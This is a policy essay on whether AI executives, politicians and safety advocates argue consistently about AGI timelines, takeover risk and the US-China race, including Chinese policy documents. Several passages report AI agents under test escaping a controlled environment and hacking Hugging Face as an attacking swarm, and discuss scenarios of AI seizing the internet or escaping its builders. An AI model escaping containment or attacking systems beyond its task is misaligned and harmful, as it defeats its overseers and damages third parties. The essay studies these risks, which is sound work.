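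A count like this measures emphasis, but it can't show which race OpenAI had in mind. All three requests would help a company win customers even if superintelligence never came. Altman's testimony is also consistent with a race for customers. He said that foreign governments had asked how democratic AI could "become the global standard", and he offered to help them build data centres if they invested in Stargate, a $500 billion American infrastructure project.

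An older episode is more damaging, but it isn't an example of selective belief, which concerns the forecast for AI itself. According to the New Yorker, as Transformer relays it, Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in 2025, found no sign of a major Chinese investment in any such project. If Altman had no good evidence for the claim, he was at best careless with facts about China, and that would be a reason to trust him less on that subject.

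### OpenAI's turn towards slowing down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own model training. He said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden". On 29 July he told people on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

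His colleagues' positions shifted in the same direction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established" (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026)). Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need AI to defend themselves against other AI. Pachocki accepted that need but didn't think it excused recklessness.

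On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Altman replied the same day that he agreed, and that OpenAI would copy Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces the post. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The remark is consistent with Musk's signing of a 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, but it is too short to support a judgment about xAI.

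Altman's record now looks like this.

| Date | Occasion | What he said about the level of AI | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate hearing on regulating AI | Future models might copy themselves and escape | Licences and tests before release |
| May 2025 | Senate hearing on winning the race | AGI by January 2029 | No rules that slow American companies |
| July 2026 | Podcast and visit to Congress | New capability levels that society must prepare for | Legislation to slow development |
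| September 2026 | Interview and post | Already "superhuman" in many capabilities | Pacing, with outside evaluators |

The last column changes direction twice, but the entries in the third column are consistent with each other, as are other remarks. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* reports that OpenAI aims to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. That is a goal, not a forecast, but nobody who thought AGI was decades away would set it. In a 2026 plan, OpenAI wrote that AI doing AI research would become the "determining factor of the pace of progress within the next few years", and proposed an international body that could slow development (The Decoder). So the forecast stayed roughly the same, or shortened a little, while the policy changed.

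Altman's explanation for the latest change is only partly convincing. In an interview on 3 September, he declined to base the case for caution on the Hugging Face incident alone and pointed to "the fact that we are making such rapid progress" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). But he had already predicted rapid progress in May 2025, when he told the Senate that he saw no reason for the advances to stop. Progress that matches a prediction shouldn't by itself change the policy someone based on that prediction.

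His best defence is that, according to Tech Newsday, he found progress inside the leading laboratories faster and more disruptive than he had anticipated. He also learned from the July incident how badly a group of present-day agents could behave, which he couldn't have inferred from a predicted date for AGI. Both are good reasons to change his views. The fairest remaining criticism is probably that in 2025 he believed AGI was close but didn't act on half of what followed from that belief.

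Altman's statements are therefore consistent if we read him as always expecting AGI soon but changing his mind about how much caution it called for. To overturn this verdict, a critic would need to show that he dismissed AGI as distant, or its dangers as fantasy, when someone proposed a rule he disliked. If an internal message from early 2025 showed that OpenAI still considered licensing necessary but thought it was the wrong thing to tell the administration, that would suggest something closer to lying.

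### Amodei on chips

Anthropic has asked for chip controls and safety rules for years, and Amodei has argued for both on the grounds that powerful AI will arrive soon. When Anthropic sent the White House its proposals for the Action Plan in March 2025, Semafor reported that he expected powerful AI as early as 2026. Its top suggestions were tighter security, restrictions on chip exports and more energy infrastructure. In January 2026 he published an essay in which, by Semafor's summary, powerful AI "could be two years away" and would soon be better than humans at essentially everything. He warned that AI might seize power or that autocratic states might use it for repression. He wanted democracies to outpace the autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

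(Read literally, the early end of his forecast slipped by a year or two between those reports. Summaries by journalists are a poor basis for measuring such a thing, and in any case he applied the later date to both dangers.)

The same month, at Davos, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, 2026). The comparison makes sense only on a forecast like his, in which the chips soon run something that decides wars. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy for Anthropic, gave a Senate committee a more practical reason for restricting chip sales in December 2025. Chhabra (2025) testified that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power but meaningfully lags only in computing power. Chip controls target that shortage.

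Anthropic has also said it fears Chinese leadership in AI because authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers, who can refuse, and powerful AI may remove that need. This could happen only if the AI obeyed the Chinese Communist Party, so to be consistent, Anthropic has to assume the same probability that AI can be controlled here as when it warns about safety.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

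In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents behaved like a fanatical collective and attacked targets unrelated to its task. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

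He proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone else did. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

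Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. Bauschard accuses him of contradicting himself by describing AI that could escape human control when he discusses safety, but assuming that the same systems will obey their government when he discusses China.

The passage that Bauschard quotes doesn't support this. Amodei writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks", and then that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He sees some danger both if China loses control of its AI and if China keeps control and uses it, which are the two cases that the probability formulas separate.

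A smaller inconsistency remains. In the same passage, Amodei writes that US companies are "carefully preventing" the alignment risks, but earlier in the essay he writes that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, and that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but he needs to show that they are, and by how much, because the case for keeping an American lead depends partly on this difference.

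Unlike Trump, Amodei also says how he would use a lead, which is to give companies time to align and check their models. This explains why he wants both chip controls and a slowdown. Suppose the American lead is nine months. If the companies use all nine, China catches up, and they are still at least three months short of the extra year he hopes for. They can get the rest only by lengthening the lead with chip controls or by persuading China to slow down too.

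In his later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he now proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That position is coherent even with China still competing, and Anna Lindqvist could have given the same answer about her own country's rival.

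The objection to Altman applies to Amodei as well. Someone who expected powerful AI as early as 2026 should not have needed to see the summer of 2026 to learn that progress would be fast. Amodei argues that slowing down used to be pointless because models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their alignment, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time is useful now because current models can misbehave in instructive ways. This is a real reason that doesn't depend on his forecast having changed, but it doesn't explain why the useful moment came in September 2026 rather than, say, a year earlier.

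### The charge of self-interest

Critics see a commercial motive in each of Anthropic's positions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that the company's proposals for mandatory testing would revive accusations that it wanted to lock in its own dominance, or that it used frightening scenarios as marketing. Recommending that everyone slow down is also easier for a company in the lead than for one that is behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race driven by commercial incentives is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think AI companies should police themselves.

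Critics have the same suspicion about the chip controls. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people believe AI determines national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to weaken China. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) thinks Amodei is agitating for a cold war over AI, and notes that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China".

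Xiang may well be right that the policies interfere with each other, but both rest on the same forecast. The commercial criticisms are compatible with any forecast, since a company can profit from a belief it sincerely holds. They would be more informative if Anthropic's position changed whenever its interests did. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its commercial lead several times for its mission, which would count in his favour if outsiders confirmed it.

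On the record, Anthropic applies short timelines to both competition and safety, so the verdict is that its arguments are consistent. Its best defence is that chip controls create the time that a slowdown would use. The verdict would have to change if Anthropic began to call loss of control a remote worry after a Chinese company took the lead, or if it turned down a verifiable agreement that bound China and the United States equally and gave no reason unrelated to its market share.

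### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips AI companies use, draws the opposite conclusion about exports. It called the controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others, has also resisted stronger controls.

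Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, made the chipmakers' case at length in the May 2025 hearing. In the official record (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*), she calls AI "the most transformative technology of our time" and says the country must keep running faster because it is in a race. She also asks the government not to make American chips too hard to buy, because she expects partners who can't get them to adopt alternatives that are less advanced today but will mature over time.

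Calling for speed against a rival is consistent with asking for looser export rules if the race is for market share, because speed produces better chips and exports spread them. For Su, winning means that the rest of the world builds on American platforms, and she expects the outcome to shape the economy and national security "for decades to come". She also talks about technologies maturing over time, which people who expect the race to end suddenly with one winner don't usually do. Her testimony refers to international partners and not to China, so it doesn't commit her to supplying the rival with chips.

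Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chips largely because they describe different kinds of competition. Each company's position suits its interests and follows reasonably well from its own forecast.

Nvidia is consistent on the market-race reading, and its best defence is that its case for exports does not depend on AGI. The test for Jensen Huang, its chief executive, is whether he keeps to that reading in other sales pitches. If he told investors or foreign governments that they must buy chips now because superintelligence will soon determine which nations matter, he could not consistently tell Congress that chips sold to China are ordinary exports. He would have to explain why it is safe to help a rival build superintelligence.

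### China as an argument against regulation

Technology companies were warning Congress about China well before Washington worried about AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that the United States would fall behind them if it restricted work on areas such as facial recognition. Transformer contrasts this with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, when he was courting the Chinese government.

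Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill, repeated the warning in 2024. The bill would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm of the investor who likened AI to a toaster, paid for a website aimed at Californians, with the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead".

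In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to back candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has started two super PACs, one focused on AI policy in California and the other on candidates for state office.

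An argument that already applied to facial recognition in 2018 can't depend on superintelligence. Companies accused of selective belief can therefore reply that they have always meant an ordinary contest between industries. But if "China will overtake us" counts against any rule on any technology, a legislator can learn little from it about the particular rule being considered.

Zuckerberg no longer talks only about ordinary technology, though. In July 2026 he argued that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would keep a few firms and states from controlling the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anyone who expects superintelligence has to explain why people will be able to control it, and the more widely it spreads, the more reliable that control has to be. If 1,000 organisations each ran a superintelligence, and each had an independent 0.1 percent chance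 of losing control of it, the chance that at least one would lose control is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000). Zuckerberg could answer that the other 999 systems would contain the uncontrolled one, which may be true, but he would need to give an argument for it.

It is unclear whether Meta's belief in transformative AI is selective. Its best defence is that no single holder of superintelligence could dominate if everyone had some. This view is consistent and treats China and American companies alike. Meta would be showing selective belief if it promised investors superintelligence within a few years but told state legislators that the idea was too speculative to regulate.

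At OpenAI, the conflict is between two people. Brockman's super PAC opposes policies in the name of beating China, while Altman supports legislation to slow AI down. The two men may disagree, or Brockman may accept a single federal law but not fifty state laws. Either way, the conflict is within the company and doesn't show that either man believes selectively. Legislators can still reasonably ask which of them speaks for OpenAI.

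### How much the Transformer investigation shows

Much of this lobbying record comes from an article in Transformer, which draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They trace the China argument through export controls, military contracts and deregulation. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI War". He had earlier told a House subcommittee that the country that best integrates new technology into warfare wins. Scale AI received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get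 it done.

The article also compares the companies' claims about China with Chinese documents. China's main plan for using AI across its economy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the latest five-year plan mentions general AI only as something to "explore". Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that do aim for AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. If the article is right, P(rival first|S) is lower than the companies imply, though a company could overestimate this probability and still be consistent.

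The evidence that the argument is widely used is strong, and readers can check the advertisements, contracts and testimony for themselves. The evidence of selective belief is weaker, because the paper selects statements that illustrate a story about lobbying and rarely compares a company representative's remarks about China with the same person's remarks about safety. The paper also grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

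Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation also funds the centre where the author works as a resident journalist. It gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It also funded RAND and the Georgetown think tank CSET, which helped to shape the Biden administration's approach to China. The foundation therefore helped to pay for part of what the article criticises. The article's call for international cooperation on safety fits the foundation's concerns, but its scepticism about a race to AGI is unfavourable to organisations the foundation has supported. Readers might reasonably check the article's choice of examples more carefully than its quotations.

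### What companies tell investors

A company's statements to investors are also useful to check, because a company that exaggerates to them can face lawsuits. A company with selective beliefs might tell investors that AI will soon do most work but tell regulators that AI is an ordinary tool.

Anthropic's planned pitch to investors doesn't fit that pattern. According to Karpf, the company claims a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion, which is the yearly revenue it could earn if it captured every possible sale. That is about a quarter of the world's annual output. A market that size makes sense only if AI can do a large share of the world's work, which is also what Amodei tells governments. However, the figure has no date attached, and it is a ceiling on revenue rather than a forecast.

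Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote that the free world's survival is at stake, has invested on his forecast. Shortly after publishing it, he started a hedge fund that buys shares mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. It gives him a reason to keep promoting the forecast, but it also shows that he tells investors and the public the same thing and stands to lose if AI falls short of it.

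Anthropic's planned share sale will allow a better test. Companies selling shares to the American public have to publish a prospectus that describes the business and lists the risks to it. A reader could check whether those risks include Amodei's worry that a swarm of agents might seize the internet within 6 to 12 months, and compare the company's projected growth with the slowdown he has asked for. If the prospectus mentions loss of control only in boilerplate and assumes that progress continues at full speed, Anthropic will need to explain why the prospectus differs from what Amodei has said.

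## Testing safety advocates and critics of the race

Most people who warn about an AI catastrophe have nothing to sell, but rival countries are an awkward subject for them. If a rival will build superintelligence anyway, stopping development at home looks futile, so a campaigner has a reason to downplay the rival, as Anna Lindqvist did in her interview. To find out whether real advocates do the same, we need to test them as strictly as we test politicians and executives.

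### The reverse charge

Suppose a campaigner says that AI may take power from humanity within a few years, and also that the race with China is a fiction. An AI that could defeat every government at once could presumably defeat one. A government that controlled such an AI could overpower its rivals, which is what advocates of racing fear. To hold both views, the campaigner has to explain why this won't happen.

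People who think superintelligence would kill everybody, whoever built it, have at least as much reason as China hawks to care whether China is building it, because an American halt would not save anyone if China went ahead. The claim that China isn't really trying would be very good news to them if true, and they should check it as carefully as any other claim their lives depended on.

It helps to ask what the campaigner means by "fiction". They may mean that China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first, or that reaching it first would bring no lasting advantage. Some people mean only that companies talk about a race because they want to avoid regulation. Companies could do that even if the race were real, so this doesn't answer the charge.

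### Nobody would control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present training methods give an AI goals nobody chose, and that a superintelligence would pursue those goals at our expense regardless of which country built it. On their view, a Chinese superintelligence would kill the Chinese leadership along with everyone else.

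This removes the inconsistency completely. They assume the AI is as powerful when they answer the question about China as when they warn about takeover, and no state dominates because no state controls it. Their policy is also consistent with this view. They want an international ban that binds both the United States and China, and they want governments to be ready to destroy data centres that violate it. They would not need to plan for attacks on Chinese data centres if they thought China's programme was hype.

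Yudkowsky and Soares are consistent, then, if we read them as claiming that loss of control is close to certain. If either of them said that a Chinese project could safely be ignored because its models were weak, that would count against their consistency, unless they also lowered their estimate of the danger from American models of the same strength.

They may be wrong to be so sure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Advocates who share Hadshar's uncertainty can't rely on the book's answer. If they put the chance of people losing control of a superintelligence at 20 percent, they still have to say what its owner would do with it in the other 80 percent of cases.

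Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a related argument against the "entente" strategy that Amodei described in 2024. Under that strategy, a coalition of democracies would stay ahead in AI, turn its lead into military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up competing. Tegmark calls the contest a suicide race and thinks the coalition would lose control of its own AGI before using it against anyone.

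Some of Tegmark's critics fear permanent dictatorship far more than extinction. He replies that building AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it would be crazy even for people with that fear. The two sides may agree that an obedient superintelligence would probably lead to dictatorship, and disagree only about how likely it is to obey. If so, their dispute about China is really about control of AI.

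Tegmark wants both countries to build "tool AI" instead of AGI. By this he means AI that its developers have shown to be controllable, much as aircraft makers have to show that a plane is safe. He expects nuclear deterrence to continue as before, leaving neither country with a reason to attack the other.

I find this last step weaker than the rest. A government can use a controllable tool against another government. If such tools became good enough to locate every missile submarine, deterrence would fail even if no one lost control of them. So Tegmark is consistent if we read him as saying that AGI would escape its builders, but his alternative also requires tools to stay both controllable and too weak to disarm a nuclear power. He would need to explain what would keep them that weak.

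### Leads are short

Another answer is that being first wouldn't matter much because everyone else would soon catch up. Arbel and Tokson make the fullest case for this in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach succeeded, and four months later DeepSeek had its own reasoning model.

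Companies also copy one another by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese developers.

They acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI knowledge, however, spreads through papers, hired researchers and the products themselves.

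The record of 2026 mostly supports them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent evaluation, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to a Chinese overview by Zhou Li published in September. Anyone can download Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Analysis from the same year, cited in UnHerd, put Chinese models at least a few months behind American ones. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations asked what the winner could do with a lead of perhaps six months that would put it in a categorically different position.

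How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. Suppose a system's capability, on some scale, doubles every year. A six-month lead then makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI is improving itself and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. Both rates are invented, and nobody has a scale on which 64 times means anything precise, but a lead of a few months could plausibly be trivial in the first case and decisive in the second.

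Short leads therefore remove the inconsistency only for people who expect AI to improve gradually. Many warnings about takeover rely on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research until it far surpasses humans. An advocate who expects that can't cite the history of chatbots to show that rivals always catch up in four months. Doing so would make their position inconsistent about how quickly AI will become powerful, rather than about how powerful it will be.

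Arbel and Tokson at least recognize the problem. They doubt that self-improvement would bring a lasting lead, because that would require exponential returns and technologies usually show diminishing returns. They also expect hardware and electricity to become the bottleneck. This view is reasonable, but anyone who holds it should expect an escaping AI to run into the same bottlenecks.

If AI models are easy to copy, more organisations could obtain a dangerous one and lose control of it. People who dismiss the risk of Chinese dominance because models are easy to copy should therefore worry more about Chinese accidents.

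### China isn't trying to win

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on catastrophic risks, denies the premise about the rival's aims. In his 2026 chapter *The most dangerous fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The fiction is dangerous because acting on it could bring about the race it describes. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has also resisted the idea that Beijing is racing to AGI.

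Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is consistent if read to mean that superintelligence would be powerful and that China isn't racing to get it. If China isn't racing, it is less likely to get superintelligence first, and the forecast for AI itself doesn't change. An appeal to China's peaceful intentions wouldn't lower the chance of China getting it first.

But it leaves much of the reverse charge unanswered. It doesn't address the possibility that an American government reaches superintelligence first and uses it against everybody else. It also depends on Chinese policy, which can change within a year, unlike the answer that nobody would control the system. And a country can build dangerous AI as a follower, so someone worried about loss of control would still have reason to worry about a Chinese superintelligence that arrived six months after an American one.

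Rendall and colleagues address most of this openly. They accept that superintelligence might give one state a decisive advantage, that this state might not be the United States, and that losing control could end in extinction. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing", but warn that it might feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. They add that the American government hasn't consistently acted like a racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They pass the test on an ordinary reading because they apply the same forecast throughout.

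Mark Beall, who lobbies Congress on AI safety, does too. In written testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) described a race towards superintelligence and wrote that any nation that built it "in today's environment – and particularly a hostile nation" could cause an existential crisis. Whether or not his conclusion is right, he takes the hostile nation and the superintelligence equally seriously, as Lindqvist could have done.

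The advocates had an advantage over the politicians in these tests, because the evidence about them came from books, papers and written testimony. Authors revise such texts many times and usually remove contradictions before anyone else sees them, whereas a president answering reporters can't revise. A fair comparison would also include what the advocates said in interviews and on social media, where answers like Lindqvist's are more likely.

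### What China has said and done

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim had good support at the end of 2025. The Chinese government's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, is a plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Its headline targets are for uptake of AI-equipped devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected one decisive invention would probably not measure success by uptake.

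China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that when Beijing used the Chinese term for AGI in 2017, it could safely be read as "general-purpose AI". That reading no longer works. But the new plan calls only for exploring AGI, and its executive summary doesn't mention it. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is about to change everything.

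Company leaders have gone further. In October 2025, NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* described a keynote by Alibaba's chief executive as a shift in China's approach. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collected more statements in November.

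| Organisation | What it or its leaders have said or done | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" | NBC News |
| DeepSeek | Its founder named three bets on AGI: mathematics and coding, language, and models that handle several kinds of input | Qian |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Wants its next model to be "fully self-training" | jacquesthibs |
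| Tencent | Its chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI, "a very plain idea" | jacquesthibs |
| MiniMax | Claimed in February 2026 that AI generated 80 percent of its newly committed code | Qian |
| Huawei | Its founder says China's focus is on using AI for practical development problems | Qian |

Some of this is salesmanship. Qian notes that Zhipu's chief executive talked about a self-improving loop shortly before his company sold shares to the public. But laboratories may also be doing more than they say. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days, and described the work in the language of the AI+ Initiative, without mentioning recursive self-improvement. If researchers can do this work without naming it, the absence of "AGI" from a Chinese policy document is weaker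 evidence than it seems.

Many Chinese scientists also mean something different by AGI. They think it will need a body, or at least long experience of the physical world, which suggests a slower route through robots and factories. Qian suspects that the shortage of computing power has encouraged this theory, which suits a country with plenty of factories and too few advanced chips.

Spending supports the same conclusion as the shortage. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is roughly a tenth of what the American Stargate project alone has announced. UnHerd describes American laboratories as far ahead in both investment and computing capacity. A serious attempt to reach superintelligence first would probably need much more money, unless the physical route proves to be the right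 one.

The Chinese science writer Fang Shimin gives testimony on the other side. In an October 2026 essay on China's AI "great leap forward", he says everyone in the country, from top to bottom, is excited about AI and wants to overtake the United States. He describes a conference at Tsinghua University where a dean from Peking University promised that China would win within three to five years. Fang also says China could never permit a debate about whether AI might wipe out humanity.

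He was wrong about that. In February, China Daily had already published an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence and why safety should come first. The more striking example appeared six weeks after Fang's essay.

### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article signed Qing Yuan on the global governance of AI. The author writes that frontier models have already shown signs of slipping out of human control, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

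One passage in a long article is limited evidence. Some Chinese readers take the key term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, and some observers think the warning may be only the journal's own view. Xi Jinping had used milder words in July. Chen Zhimin, writing in the *People's Daily* in August, quotes him as saying that AI should be a trusted tool and must always stay under human control. In June, Yang Jianlei had written in *Hongqi Wengao*, *Qiushi*'s sister journal, that AI is a tool of production with no consciousness or independent judgement. The contrast between the June and November articles doesn't necessarily mean that the journals' positions changed, since different people wrote them.

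The *Qiushi* article should face the same test as everyone else's. If AI could threaten human survival, other governments have good reason to treat it as a security matter. Yet Qing Yuan criticises unnamed countries for treating too much of AI as a matter of national security and for repeatedly imposing export controls. The author never asks China to slow down, and proposes that cooperation start with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which lacks the urgency that a risk of extinction would call for.

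Qing Yuan could reply that export controls destroy the trust that joint safety work requires, and that easy subjects have to come first because the great powers are deadlocked. Both replies are compatible with the warning. But the article doesn't address whether a superintelligent AI could let one state overpower the others, so we can't tell whether it is consistent. The position would start to look selective if Qing Yuan told a Chinese audience that China had to build superintelligence before America did, and told foreigners that American fears of a Chinese lead were paranoia.

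In 2026, AGI entered China's Five-Year Plan as a separate goal, several Chinese companies began to talk openly about AI that improves itself, a leading party journal acknowledged that such AI might threaten everyone's survival, and Chinese models drew closer to American ones. But China still emphasized practical uses, was short of chips and spent less than the United States, and no Chinese Manhattan Project is publicly known.

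"China isn't racing to AGI" was a fair summary in 2025. As of December 2026, it still holds for the central government, at least in public, but it's misleading about companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but mostly don't expect superintelligence, which would explain some of the mixed evidence, though Alibaba is an obvious exception, judging by its roadmap. An advocate who still uses the 2025 version without qualification isn't necessarily a selective believer. But it's fair to ask why someone who closely follows every new American model hasn't looked at a Chinese one since DeepSeek's R1.

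### Doubting both

Some critics of the race never claimed that AI would soon overpower people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI, like electricity, may transform society, but over decades, because organisations need time to rearrange their work around it. They doubt that the usual idea of superintelligence is useful, and they expect people to keep control of AI with fairly ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what systems can access.

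On that view, a sudden AI takeover and a sudden national victory are unlikely for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent if their claim is that powerful AI will arrive slowly. They can even accept that AI will be transformative, since the industrial revolution also took decades.

In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation critical of technology companies, argued that the promise of AGI and the contest with China both help companies win public support and escape regulation. The institute is consistent in doubting both, but its evidence is mainly about who gains from the two forecasts, and a forecast that benefits companies can still be true.

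Arbel and Tokson seem at first to belong to the same camp. For most of their essay, they treat AI as another competitive industry and call an American lead "not qualitatively different" from a lead in any other. When they later discuss superintelligence, however, they call its strategic advantages "potentially enormous" and describe racing to build it before anyone can align it as "collective suicide with extra steps".

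A lead can't be both ordinary and enormous. The two passages are consistent if the first is about AI below superintelligence and the second is about a system its builders couldn't control, and the essay gives some support to this reading. But on this reading Arbel and Tokson are no longer sceptics. Their position is closer to Tegmark's, and their claim that the benefits of winning are small and temporary holds only until somebody learns to align a superintelligence.

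Brookings, a think tank in Washington, published a narrower kind of doubt after Trump approved the sale of H200 chips to China in December 2025. The author argued that critics of the sales were assuming superintelligence was imminent, while the evidence suggested progress had "plateaued", so strict controls might only cost American companies their largest foreign market. The author states this assumption more honestly than most people who write about chips. But the piece covers only competition, so we can't judge its consistency without knowing whether the author would also use a plateau to argue against safety rules.

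The plateau in AI progress, if there was one, has ended. Amodei called for a slowdown partly because progress had sped up so much since the summer, and Rendall and colleagues describe coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. The Chinese record shows the same speed. An argument for selling chips that relied on slow progress in early 2026 needs a new premise by the end of the year.

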